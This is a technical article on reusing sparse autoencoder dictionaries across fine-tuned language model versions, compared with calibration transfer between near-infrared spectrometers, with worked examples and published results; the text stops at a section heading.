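# Transferring sparse dictionaries across model checkpoints and fine-tunes without retraining

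## What a sparse dictionary is and what a transfer must preserve

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions that researchers use to break the internal state of a language model into parts they can name. One direction may stand for French text, another for errors in computer code. Researchers fit the dictionary to one version of a model. If the developer then trains the model further, the dictionary still describes the older version. Transferring the dictionary means making it work for the newer version without refitting it from scratch.

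The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dates its use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes with a list of numbers for each one. The list at a given point in the computation is called an activation vector, or activation. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, one vector called the residual stream passes through the whole network at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the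 model stores for that token. Each layer applies a linear projection to the stream, computes something from the result, and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Most neurons, the single units of a layer, do not stand for one concept, and many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet by hand and found that the typical neuron was active in multiple unrelated contexts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give superposition as a likely cause of polysemanticity. A network in superposition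 stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all lie at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. The overlap does little harm as long as each feature is rarely active, but the direction of a single concept then involves many neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of dictionary features with every neuron in the preceding layers, and for 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

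In theory, the coordinates of the residual stream are even less meaningful than neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. In practice, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms that some coordinates do stand out, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. The rotation argument matters for transfer because two models can give identical outputs while the same direction means different things inside them, and no test of behaviour would reveal the difference. A fine-tuned model is a better prospect than an unrelated one because its training starts from the parent's weights, and so from the parent's coordinates.

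### The sparse autoencoder

The usual form of a sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder. In the formulation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large open release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and with simplified symbols, the two steps are:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers, and f is its code, a vector of M numbers, with M much larger than n. Each entry of the code belongs to one feature. Row i of the encoder matrix E is feature i's detecting direction, and column i of the decoder matrix D is its writing direction. The vectors b and c are offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ makes the code sparse by setting most of its entries to zero.

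Early SAEs used a ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, together with a training penalty on the sum of the entries. That penalty also shrinks the entries that should stay large. Two later rules avoid the problem. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use TopK, which keeps the K largest entries and zeroes the rest. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and zeroes every entry below it. Training a JumpReLU dictionary means minimising

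‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second counts the non-zero entries, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The choice of rule matters later on. TopK fixes the number of active features in advance, whereas under JumpReLU the number can rise or fall when somebody applies the dictionary to a changed model.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the stream has only three dimensions and the dictionary four features, that all offsets are zero, and that each feature detects and writes along the same direction. A token in a French contract produces the activation x = (3.0, 1.3, 1.5). The encoder multiplies x by each direction:

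| Feature label | Direction | Score on x |
|---|---|---|
| legal text | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 |
| French | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.98 |
| cookery | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.14 |
| arithmetic | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.60 |

TopK with K = 2 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both keep the first two scores. The decoder then adds 3.00 times the first direction to 1.98 times the second and gets (3.00, 1.19, 1.58). This reconstruction is close to x, and a person can read the code as "legal text, in French".

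### Measuring a dictionary

Three numbers recur in the literature. L0 is the average number of active features per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary with the crudest possible guess, which is to predict the average activation x̄ every time:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than the crude guess. For the third number, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. This rise in next-token loss depends on how the errors affect the model's later computation, while FVU depends only on their size.

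FVU and the increase in loss can rank dictionaries differently. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of training dictionaries with less compute for Pythia-1B, a small open model. Two of them reached almost the same FVU, 0.189 and 0.188, but the first raised the loss by 6.6% and the second by 8.1%.

Some papers instead report the share of loss "recovered" relative to replacing the activation with zeros. This measure makes reconstructions look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The largest dictionary of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million features for GPT-4, scored 98.2%. Yet with the dictionary spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

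Dictionaries are imperfect even on the model they were trained on. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries that used fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves an FVU of up to 0.35. A transferred dictionary should therefore be judged against one trained directly on the new model, not against perfect reconstruction.

### What changes between versions, and what a new dictionary costs

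Developers change a model in several ways after its first training run. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict more text, often from a field such as law or medicine. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Safety training uses either of the last two methods to teach it, for instance, to refuse dangerous requests. All of these change the weights, so the same text produces different activations, which can make a dictionary fail. The dictionary can also fail because the text itself usually changes. A chat model, for instance, handles conversations in a fixed format that rarely occurs in the original training data.

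Lieberum and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already has and adds some new chat-specific ones, with little effect on next-token prediction. If they are right, most of an old dictionary should stay usable, but it will have gaps in the newly trained behaviour, which is often what an auditor wants to inspect.

Training a new dictionary for every model version would avoid the need for transfer, but it takes a lot of compute. The Gemma Scope team trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Their main release contains more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total, and it required more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train their largest GPT-4 dictionary. Ghilardi and colleagues calculate that a dictionary for a single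 layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 features per dimension of the residual stream, has about 1.07 billion parameters. Because researchers usually train a separate dictionary for every layer, and often for several sites within a layer, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists compute among the main barriers to wider use.

The features must then be labeled. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) automates this with language models. One model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a description. A second uses the description to try to pick out the passages, or the marked words, on which the feature is active. Writing descriptions costs about $200 per million features. Checking them costs $588 to $676 per hundred thousand with Llama 70b as the judge, and about nine times as much with Claude Sonnet 3.5. At the Llama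 prices, the 30 million features of Gemma Scope would cost about $6,000 to describe and $176,000 to $203,000 to check by one of these methods. Checking also cost more than describing in a smaller project. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending $5 to explain 540 features and $45 to score the explanations.

### Frozen, mapped and adapted dictionaries

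The least compute-intensive alternative to retraining is a frozen dictionary, meaning the old dictionary applied unchanged to the new model's activations. It can work only to the extent that the new model still uses the old directions.

A mapped dictionary adds one fitted step. Researchers run both versions of the model on the same tokens and collect paired activations, x from the old model and y from the new. They then fit an alignment map, a matrix A and an offset a, so that Ay + a is as close as possible to x. The old encoder takes Ay + a as input, and a map in the opposite direction carries the reconstruction back to the new model. Chemists use the same method to transfer a calibration between spectrometers. An alignment map could completely undo a pure rotation of the stream, but it cannot add a feature that the old dictionary lacks.

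An adapted dictionary is an old dictionary trained further on the new model's activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gemma Scope 2* for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, training the base-model dictionaries further on those models' responses to public sets of user prompts. They report that starting from the base-model dictionaries sped up convergence and made the adapted dictionaries directly comparable with the originals. Further training can change any feature, though, so an old label on an adapted dictionary is a guess until someone checks it. Crosscoders are new dictionaries trained jointly on several model versions, so they fall outside these options.

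### Four things to preserve

A transfer can preserve how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, which inputs make a feature fire, what the feature causes downstream, and how accurately its label describes it. Preserving one of these does not guarantee preserving the others.

Reconstruction is the easiest to measure, using FVU and the spliced loss at a similar L0. Both are averages, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens can fail without noticeably changing either. Reconstruction can even improve while features lose their original meaning. Suppose that fine-tuning turns the direction for French in the invented model from (0, 0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.96, 0.28), and the contract now produces the activation (3, 1.92, 0.56). Under JumpReLU with the same threshold, the frozen dictionary codes it as 3.0 of legal text, 1.6 of French and 1.2 of cookery, although the contract contains no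 cookery. The reconstruction is exact, which is better than on the old model, and the only sign of a problem is that three features are active instead of two. Under TopK with K = 2, the cookery feature stays off, and the reconstruction has a squared error of about 11% of the activation's squared length.

To see whether a feature still fires on the same inputs, researchers can run the same text through both versions of the model and compare the feature's activity token by token. A change in when or how strongly it fires is called feature drift. A feature can fire when its concept is absent, or fail to fire when the concept is present. The second error is harder to detect, and it means a missed case for anyone who uses the feature as an alarm. Templeton and colleagues could check fairly well that a concept was present whenever its feature fired strongly, but they had more difficulty measuring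 whether the feature fired whenever the concept was present.

Testing what a feature causes, as opposed to what activates it, requires an intervention. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes. Removing it from the stream mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that follows in words such as "let's". When Templeton and colleagues forced a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activity, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. A feature's inputs and effects do not always match this closely. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Further training could also alter the later layers that read a feature's writing direction, so that the feature fires on the same tokens as before but has a different effect.

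Finally, the label is a sentence that a person or a model wrote about the feature, and it may have been wrong from the start. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still earned a high score, because the scoring method rewarded catching true cases far more than avoiding false ones. A loose label can stay true even after the feature drifts considerably, while a precise one may become false after a small change. How much a transfer saves also depends heavily on whether old labels can be trusted without rechecking, since at the prices above checking a description costs about thirty times as much as writing one.

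## How chemists move a calibration from one spectrometer to another

Chemists who analyse food and medicines with near-infrared light have much the same problem as people who label features. A scan takes seconds, but the statistical model that interprets it is built from slow laboratory analyses. Dardenne, in *Calibration transfer in near infrared spectroscopy*, describes databases of more than 1,000 samples per commodity, built up over many years, and names the laboratory analyses as their main cost. Repeating that work for every instrument is impractical, so chemometricians, who apply statistics to chemical measurements, have spent more than three decades developing ways to carry an existing model over to a new spectrometer, which they call calibration transfer.

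### From a spectrum to a sugar content

A near-infrared spectrometer records how strongly a sample absorbs light at hundreds of wavelengths, roughly between 780 and 2,500 nanometres. Water, sugar, fat and protein all absorb in this range, and their bands overlap, so no single wavelength gives the sugar content. Chemists instead measure many samples twice, once with the spectrometer and once in the laboratory, and fit a regression:

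ŷ = xβ + c

Here x is the spectrum, a row of absorbances, β holds one coefficient per wavelength, c is an offset and ŷ is the predicted sugar content. Fitting β is called multivariate calibration. Ordinary least squares is unstable here because neighbouring wavelengths carry almost the same information and there are often more wavelengths than samples. Chemists usually use partial least squares (PLS) regression instead, which compresses the spectrum into a few latent variables, weighted sums of absorbances that vary together with the property of interest, and then regresses the property on those.

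The coefficients fit only the instrument that produced the spectra. *Are standard sample measurements still needed to transfer multivariate calibration models* (Mishra, Nikzad-Langerodi and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual differences between instruments: light source, detector, spectral range, resolution and the position of the wavelength scale, as well as the temperature and humidity of the room. If the wavelength scale shifts, each coefficient multiplies the wrong part of the curve. A coarser resolution blends neighbouring wavelengths, and a different detector changes the height of the whole spectrum.

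The resulting errors can be large. In *PLS Subspace-Based Calibration Transfer for Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Quantitative Analysis* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2019), a model predicted the moisture of corn with a root mean square error of 0.010 on the instrument used for calibration and 1.419 on a second instrument. A model fitted from scratch to the second instrument's spectra had an error of 0.209, which is a fairer target for a transfer than 0.010. More calibration data does not solve the problem by itself. Dardenne found significant differences between instruments even with a protein model built from 13,000 samples.

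### Slope and bias correction

The oldest remedy leaves the spectra alone and corrects the predictions. A chemist measures 10 to 20 samples on the new instrument, applies the old model, and fits a straight line between the predictions and the correct values, which come either from the laboratory or from the first instrument:

y = a + bŷ

The same line then corrects every later prediction. The offset a corrects the bias, a constant error, and the slope b corrects an error that grows with the prediction.

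With so few samples, both estimates are uncertain. According to Dardenne, a bias could be due to chance if it falls within ±t·SEC/√N, where SEC is the standard error of the calibration, N is the number of samples and t is the critical value of the t distribution. For ten samples the limit is 70% of the SEC, so a chemist should ignore any smaller bias. The slope is even harder to estimate. In Dardenne's example, with ten samples and a moderate correlation, its limits are ±0.38, too wide to justify a correction. *Calibration Transfer, Part III* (2013), a column in the trade magazine *Spectroscopy*, recommends against slope corrections in general. It treats a significant difference in slope as a sign that the instrument needs a new calibration, unless some scientific principle explains the difference.

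A more basic limit is that the method uses only the prediction, so two samples with the same prediction get the same correction even if the instrument distorted their spectra differently. The chemist must also repeat the procedure for every property and every product.

### Direct standardization

Direct standardization corrects the spectrum before the old model uses it. The chemist measures a set of transfer samples on both instruments. Call their spectra X₁ on the primary instrument, where the calibration was built, and X₂ on the secondary one, with one row per sample. The chemist then looks for a matrix F that satisfies

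X₁ ≈ X₂F

The least-squares solution is F = X₂⁺X₁, where X₂⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X₂, which exists even when X₂ is not square. A new spectrum x from the secondary instrument becomes xF, and the old calibration predicts xFβ + c. Chemists don't need to know the chemistry of the transfer samples, just as researchers don't need to label the tokens behind a set of paired activations. Both this method and the piecewise version described below go back to *Multivariate Instrument Standardization* by Wang, Veltkamp and Kowalski (1991).

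In an invented example with two wavelengths, the calibration on the primary instrument is sugar = 20x₁ − 10x₂, in per cent. The secondary instrument has a lower resolution, so each of its readings combines 90% of the signal at the intended wavelength with 10% of the signal at the other. The chemist measures juices A and B on both instruments. Juice C is a new sample measured only on the secondary instrument. The table includes its primary spectrum for comparison.

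| Juice | Primary spectrum | Secondary spectrum | True sugar | Uncorrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.80, 0.40) | (0.76, 0.44) | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| B | (1.20, 0.40) | (1.12, 0.48) | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| C | (1.00, 0.60) | (0.96, 0.64) | 14.0 | 12.8 |

Solving X₁ = X₂F for juices A and B gives a matrix with 1.125 in both diagonal positions and −0.125 in the other two. Applied to juice C, it gives

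x₁ = 1.125 × 0.96 − 0.125 × 0.64 = 1.00

x₂ = −0.125 × 0.96 + 1.125 × 0.64 = 0.60

The calibration then correctly predicts 14.0. Slope and bias correction, fitted to the same two juices, would predict 14.35. This is wrong because juice C differs from A and B at the second wavelength, and a line fitted to the predictions cannot account for that.

Suppose the chemist had measured only juice A on both instruments. Many matrices would fit that one sample perfectly. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest of them, which turns every spectrum into a multiple of juice A's. The prediction for juice C becomes 15.7, an error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 with no correction.

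Real applications are usually closer to this second case. With 700 wavelengths, as in the corn data, F has 490,000 entries, and the chemist may have only 30 transfer samples to estimate them from. With so few samples, a perfect fit to them is no evidence that the map will work on others. In *Effective Calibration Transfer via Möbius and Affine Transformations*, Kneale and Booksh (2018) standardized spectra of pharmaceutical tablets between two instruments. Direct standardization had an average spectral error of about 10⁻¹³ on the tablets used for the fit, which is zero apart from rounding. On two sets of new tablets, the errors were 0.19 and 1.98.

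One remedy is ridge regression, which still estimates every entry in F but makes the estimates more stable by penalising large entries. Another is to reduce the number of unknowns by fitting the map between latent variables instead of whole spectra. Zhao, Yu and colleagues projected both instruments' spectra onto the latent variables of the primary calibration and fitted the map there, so it had to match only the directions that the calibration uses. On the corn data, this cut the error by up to 35% compared with piecewise direct standardization and did slightly better than a full recalibration.

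Chemists can also convert spectra in the opposite direction. They transform the old calibration spectra to look like spectra from the new instrument, then fit a new β to them. Dardenne calls this "forward" transfer, but Mishra and colleagues call it "backward".

### Piecewise direct standardization

The piecewise version relies on a fact about optics. If two instruments differ in resolution or in the position of their wavelength scale, the reading at 1,200 nanometres on one of them should depend only on readings near 1,200 nanometres on the other. For each primary wavelength j, the chemist therefore fits a separate small regression on a window of secondary wavelengths:

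x₁,ⱼ ≈ [x₂,ⱼ₋ₖ, …, x₂,ⱼ₊ₖ] bⱼ

The coefficients bⱼ fill the window's entries in one column of F, and the rest of that column is zero. A window of five wavelengths has five unknowns, and 20 samples are more than enough to estimate them. The coordinates of a residual stream are not ordered as wavelengths are, so this shortcut cannot be used for activations.

In Kneale and Booksh's comparison, piecewise standardization fitted its own transfer samples much less closely than the direct method, with an error of 0.41, but it did better on both sets of new tablets, with errors of 0.10 and 1.15. Thanavanich, Phuangsaijai and colleagues (2022), in *Instant quantification of sugars in milk tablets using near-infrared spectroscopy*, found a wider gap. They had calibrated a model on milk powder and wanted to use it on pressed tablets, which reflect light differently. The table gives their errors on seven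 brands of tablet, in percentage points:

| Correction | Sucrose error | Lactose error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 8.1 |
| Direct standardization | 19.3 | 23.7 |
| Piecewise direct standardization | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Direct standardization made the lactose predictions almost three times worse. For one brand of tablet, which contained artificial flavouring and no milk, it predicted 41% lactose instead of zero. All the calibration samples had been made from real milk, so the map had not been fitted to any samples like this one.

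Piecewise standardization can fail too. In *Calibration Transfer Based on Affine Invariance for NIR without Transfer Standards*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2019) moved a wheat protein model between two instruments that already agreed fairly well. The error was 0.72 without correction, 4.09 after piecewise standardization fitted to seven transfer samples, and 0.47 after slope and bias correction with six. When the instruments differ little and few samples have been measured on both, a two-parameter method like slope and bias correction can be safer than piecewise standardization, which fits thousands of parameters.

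### Choosing the transfer samples

Dardenne compares standardization to calibration and says that neither should be extrapolated. For example, a correction fitted on absorbances between 0.2 and 0.6 should not be applied to spectra outside that range. The samples used to fit the correction should therefore cover the full range of spectra, which matters far more than covering the full range of chemical composition. Dardenne's laboratory keeps separate corrections for dried and ground products, whole grains and fresh forages, and others for foods such as meat, cheese and wine.

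Because food spoils between measurements, Dardenne tried several times to use stable materials such as glass or ceramic tiles instead. The corrections were wrong, since the difference between two instruments depends partly on what they are measuring. Nikzad-Langerodi and Sobieczky (2020), in *Graph-Based Calibration Transfer*, saw the same failure when they used glass standards to correct corn spectra by direct standardization. The converted corn spectra took on features of the glass because xF is always a weighted sum of the rows of X₁, so the method can only produce mixtures of the transfer samples' spectra.

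Most of these studies use the Kennard–Stone algorithm to pick samples that cover the range. It starts with the two spectra that are furthest apart, then repeatedly adds the spectrum furthest from those already chosen. The resulting set is evenly spread and includes the extremes.

There is less agreement on how many samples to use. The column in *Spectroscopy* gives 10 to 40 per constituent as the customary number for bias correction. Dardenne used 10 out of 97 maize silage samples to move a calibration from a conventional spectrometer to a diode array instrument by piecewise standardization. The transfer was acceptable for seven of the eight properties. The exception was protein, which had an error of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for a model built directly on the second instrument.

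Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Benchtop Fourier-Transform (FT) and Portable Grating Scanning Spectrometers*, scanned 700 grape berries on a benchtop and a portable instrument and measured their soluble solids, mostly sugar, which ranged from 12.9% to 23.2%. They chose the portable instrument as the primary one because its predictions agreed better with the laboratory measurements, and calibrated its model on 550 berries. The two instruments recorded different wavelengths, so they interpolated the benchtop spectra onto the portable instrument's scale and then applied piecewise standardization. The model's error was 0.80 percentage points on portable spectra from the remaining 150 berries. On unstandardized benchtop spectra its error was 28.5 points, larger than the highest soluble solids content in the data, and standardization reduced it to 1.10 points.

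That result came from 45 transfer samples, which gave the lowest error of all the numbers tried. Above 76 samples, the transfer failed. R², the share of the variation in sugar that the predictions explain, fell below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the extra samples added redundant information, but they admit that the failure is hard to explain.

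Neither number should be read as a general rule. Xiao and colleagues chose 45 because it gave the lowest error on the same 150 berries they used to report the result, and nearby numbers did almost as well. In a second run, which kept the transfer samples out of the calibration set, the error was 1.23 with 40 samples, 1.21 with 45 and 1.24 with 50. The collapse above 76 is harder to explain, because a small windowed regression should normally become more stable with more data. It may have come from another part of their procedure, which used a nonlinear calibration. The study does show that adding transfer samples does not always help, and that the number needs testing on samples not used in the fit.

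### Transfer without shared samples

Sometimes nobody can measure the same samples twice, because the instruments are far apart, the samples spoil, or the first instrument has broken. Mishra and colleagues review methods for this situation. One of them, dynamic orthogonal projection, needs only a few control samples with known chemistry on the new instrument. The chemist compares each one with a virtual standard, a spectrum constructed from the old database to match the same chemical value. The differences between the two show which directions the change of instrument affects. If the columns of V are those directions, the projection

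x(I − VVᵀ)

removes them from every spectrum, and the chemist refits the calibration on what is left. The projection also removes any chemical information that lies in the same directions.

Other methods need no known values from the new instrument. Domain-invariant PLS finds latent variables that predict the property on the old instrument and have similar statistics on both instruments. This works only if the relation between spectrum and property has stayed the same and both sets of samples have a similar range of values. If the second batch of grapes really is sweeter, the method tends to remove that difference as if the instrument had caused it.

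When the assumptions hold, such methods can compete with standardization. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues compared how latent variables relate to predictions on the two instruments, and corrected the difference with a rotation and a shift. On corn moisture, this reduced the error from 1.61 to 0.21 without shared samples, while piecewise standardization reached 0.24 with 17 shared samples. *Cloning instruments, model maintenance and calibration transfer* (2024) notes that machine learning researchers have studied the same problem under the name "domain adaptation", and treats both literatures as work on maintaining a model whose input data have shifted.

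### Five methods on the same butter

No method has come out ahead in general. Serva, Calore and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchtop to Handheld Systems*, compared five of them on 99 samples of butter, a benchtop spectrometer and three handheld ones called Aurora, JDSU and ISC. They predicted 32 properties, including moisture, fat and individual fatty acids. The Kennard–Stone algorithm divided the samples into four groups:

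- 20 transfer samples, measured on both instruments, to fit the conversion
- 50 calibration samples, whose benchtop spectra they converted to look like handheld ones
- 10 update samples, measured on the handheld instrument and added to the calibration with their laboratory values
- 19 hold-out samples for testing

The methods were direct standardization with a ridge penalty, piecewise direct standardization, orthogonal projection, a separate straight-line correction at each wavelength (the Shenk-Westerhaus method), and a constant offset at each wavelength. Serva and colleagues abbreviate the last one as SBC, which elsewhere stands for slope and bias correction, but their method adjusts the spectra, not the predictions.

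| Handheld instrument | Correlation with benchtop spectra | Mean R² of predictions | Mean change in error relative to benchtop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.94 | 0.62 | −11.9% |
| JDSU | 0.98 | 0.57 | −7.6% |
| ISC | 0.92 | 0.35 | +25.7% |

The best method varied with the instrument and the property. Piecewise standardization was best in 27 of the 96 combinations, orthogonal projection in 25, the constant offset and the straight-line correction in 17 each, and direct standardization in 10. The count favors the piecewise method because Serva and colleagues tried it with five window sizes. Similar spectra did not guarantee a better transfer, since JDSU's raw spectra were closest to the benchtop's but Aurora gave slightly better predictions.

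For 30 of the 32 properties, the best handheld model had a lower error than the benchtop model. This advantage is probably overstated, because Serva and colleagues used the same 19 samples to choose the best of many configurations and to report its error. They warn that the results may be too optimistic for this reason. Their design also cannot separate the effect of the conversion from that of the 10 update samples, which gave every model some data from the handheld instrument.

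### Detecting a spectrum that the model does not cover

A regression returns a number for any spectrum, even one from a sample unlike those used to calibrate it. Chemometricians use two statistics to detect such samples. Both use a compressed description of the calibration spectra, such as the latent variables of a PLS model. A new spectrum x has a score tₐ on each latent variable a, and the scores together give a reconstruction x̂.

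The residual statistic, Q, measures what the reconstruction leaves out:

Q = ‖x − x̂‖²

It is the same quantity as the squared reconstruction error of a sparse dictionary. Hotelling's T² measures how far the scores are from the centre of the calibration set, with each one scaled by its usual spread sₐ:

T² = Σ tₐ² / sₐ²

A juice that is three standard deviations from the average on one latent variable, and average on all the others, has a T² of 9 and may have a Q near zero. It contains familiar substances in an unusual amount. A juice contaminated with a solvent can have an ordinary T² but a large Q, because it absorbs light in a pattern that the latent variables cannot reproduce. Chemists usually use the calibration samples to set a limit for each statistic, such as the value that 95% of the samples stay below, and distrust predictions for spectra that exceed either limit.

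Whether these checks still work depends on the transfer method. Slope and bias correction leaves the new instrument's spectra unchanged. Dardenne notes that the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is T² when computed on the scores, then flags every sample as an outlier, including the good ones. Correcting the spectra instead keeps outlier detection usable.

Direct standardization carries the opposite risk. It can make a contaminated juice look ordinary, with a small Q, because its output is always a mixture of the transfer samples' primary spectra. In the invented example with one transfer sample, every corrected spectrum was a multiple of juice A's, regardless of what was measured. A safer check would also test the unconverted spectrum against the transfer samples' spectra from the secondary instrument.

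### What counts as a successful transfer

The usual test compares the transferred model's predictions with laboratory values. Workman and Mark (2013), in *Calibration Transfer*, object that poor predictions on the second instrument may result from the transfer, but also from a bad calibration, unsuitable test samples or laboratory errors. They propose measuring the same samples on both instruments and judging the transfer by how much the two sets of predictions differ, without using laboratory values.

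To show that whether a calibration transfers is a separate question from whether it predicts accurately, Workman and Mark took data on pharmaceutical tablets measured on two spectrometers and replaced the laboratory values with random numbers. A model fitted to these numbers on the first instrument could not predict them, but its predictions on the two instruments still agreed closely. By Workman and Mark's definition, this worthless calibration transferred well. Similarly, a wrong feature label could survive a perfect transfer of its dictionary. They accept this result and ask chemists to validate the model separately.

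Serva and colleagues report both measures for their butter models. For most properties, the instrument with the lowest error against the laboratory also agreed well with the other instruments, with exceptions in both directions. A model's predictions can be close to the laboratory values on average but consistently offset from the benchtop instrument's, which matters to a dairy that compares readings from several sites.

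Kneale and Booksh use a simpler criterion, and count a transfer as failed if it predicts worse than the uncorrected spectra. In 12 comparisons on tablets from the same source as Workman and Mark's, direct standardization failed twice and piecewise standardization five times. Yet the piecewise method had produced more accurate spectra. When they converted the second instrument's spectra to match the first's, its spectral error on the test tablets was 1.15, against 1.98 for the direct method. But its error in predicting the assay value, the amount of active ingredient, was 15.1, compared with 6.0 for the direct method and 8.0 with no correction. A conversion can match the first instrument's spectra more closely on average across all wavelengths and still be wrong in the few directions that a particular prediction depends on.

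## Using the old dictionary unchanged: how well it rebuilds the new model's activations

To test a frozen dictionary, researchers run text through the new model, pass its activations to the dictionary, and measure the FVU, the L0 and the rise in next-token loss. The better tests also train a second dictionary on the new model for comparison.

### The first tests on chat models

The claim that frozen dictionaries usually work goes back to 2024, when four researchers tested the base and chat versions of three open models, Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. They trained one dictionary on the residual stream of a middle layer in each version, using text from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code. They then tested each dictionary on both versions of its model, on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile without chat formatting.

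The Mistral dictionaries had about 131,000 features and read from layer 16. When the team spliced the base model's dictionary into the chat model, the loss was nearly the same as with the chat model's own dictionary, although the base dictionary had a higher L0. Qwen gave similar results, and the chat dictionaries also worked on the base models. The team partly relied on the share of loss recovered, which is a lenient measure here. The Mistral chat model had a loss of 1.70 on this text, and zeroing the residual stream raised it to 10.37, so a dictionary that added 0.1 to the loss would still have recovered about 99% of it.

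Gemma v1 2B was the exception. Its base dictionary failed on the chat version. Chat training had changed Gemma's weights far more than is usual for a fine-tuned model, which may explain the failure.

### Tokens with very large activations

The good results for Mistral and Qwen also depend on excluding tokens whose activation vectors were unusually long (in Mistral, more than about three times the average length). These made up 0.19% of tokens in the base model and 0.22% in the chat version. Most were the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and the rest were mainly line breaks and paragraph symbols. The frozen dictionaries could not reconstruct these activations, and the errors affected how the model processed other tokens.

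Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why so few tokens matter so much. Early layers write very large values into a few dimensions at these positions, which makes them attention sinks, tokens that draw attention from the rest of the text whatever their content. The large values also stretch the activations along one direction, the first principal component, which can hold up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. If w is its share of the variance, the FVU splits into two parts:

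FVU = w × FVU₁ + (1 − w) × FVU₂

FVU₁ measures the error along the dominant direction, and FVU₂ measures the error in all other directions, which hold most of the information about the text. When w is close to 1, FVU₂ has little effect on the overall FVU. Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B had an FVU of 0.0004 but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The formula also applies to frozen dictionaries, which they did not test. Suppose the dominant direction holds 99% of the variance and a dictionary reconstructs it perfectly, but misses 30% of the remaining variance on the old model and 60% on the new one. The FVU rises from 0.003 to 0.006, and both values look excellent. Now suppose the dictionary still misses only 30% of the remaining variance on the new model, but its reconstruction is 10% too small along the dominant direction. The FVU rises from 0.003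 to 0.013, which makes this problem look worse than the first, although it is less serious.

Filtering changes the result in both directions. Delisle and Tan measured released dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, whose developers had left extreme activations out of the training data. The table shows the FVU for dictionaries with 50 active features, on the model they were trained on:

| Layer | All tokens | Without the largest 0.8% |
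|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Errors on a few tokens make a usable dictionary look worthless at layer 7, while at layer 30 the same tokens add so much variance that the dictionary looks four times better than it is on ordinary text.

The 2024 team therefore had a good reason to filter, but their result covers only the tokens they kept. Dropping the first token of each text is not a reliable substitute for filtering by length. It reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Delisle and Tan instead recommend measuring the error outside the dominant direction, which nobody did in the transfer tests described here.

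### Repairing the dictionary with five million tokens

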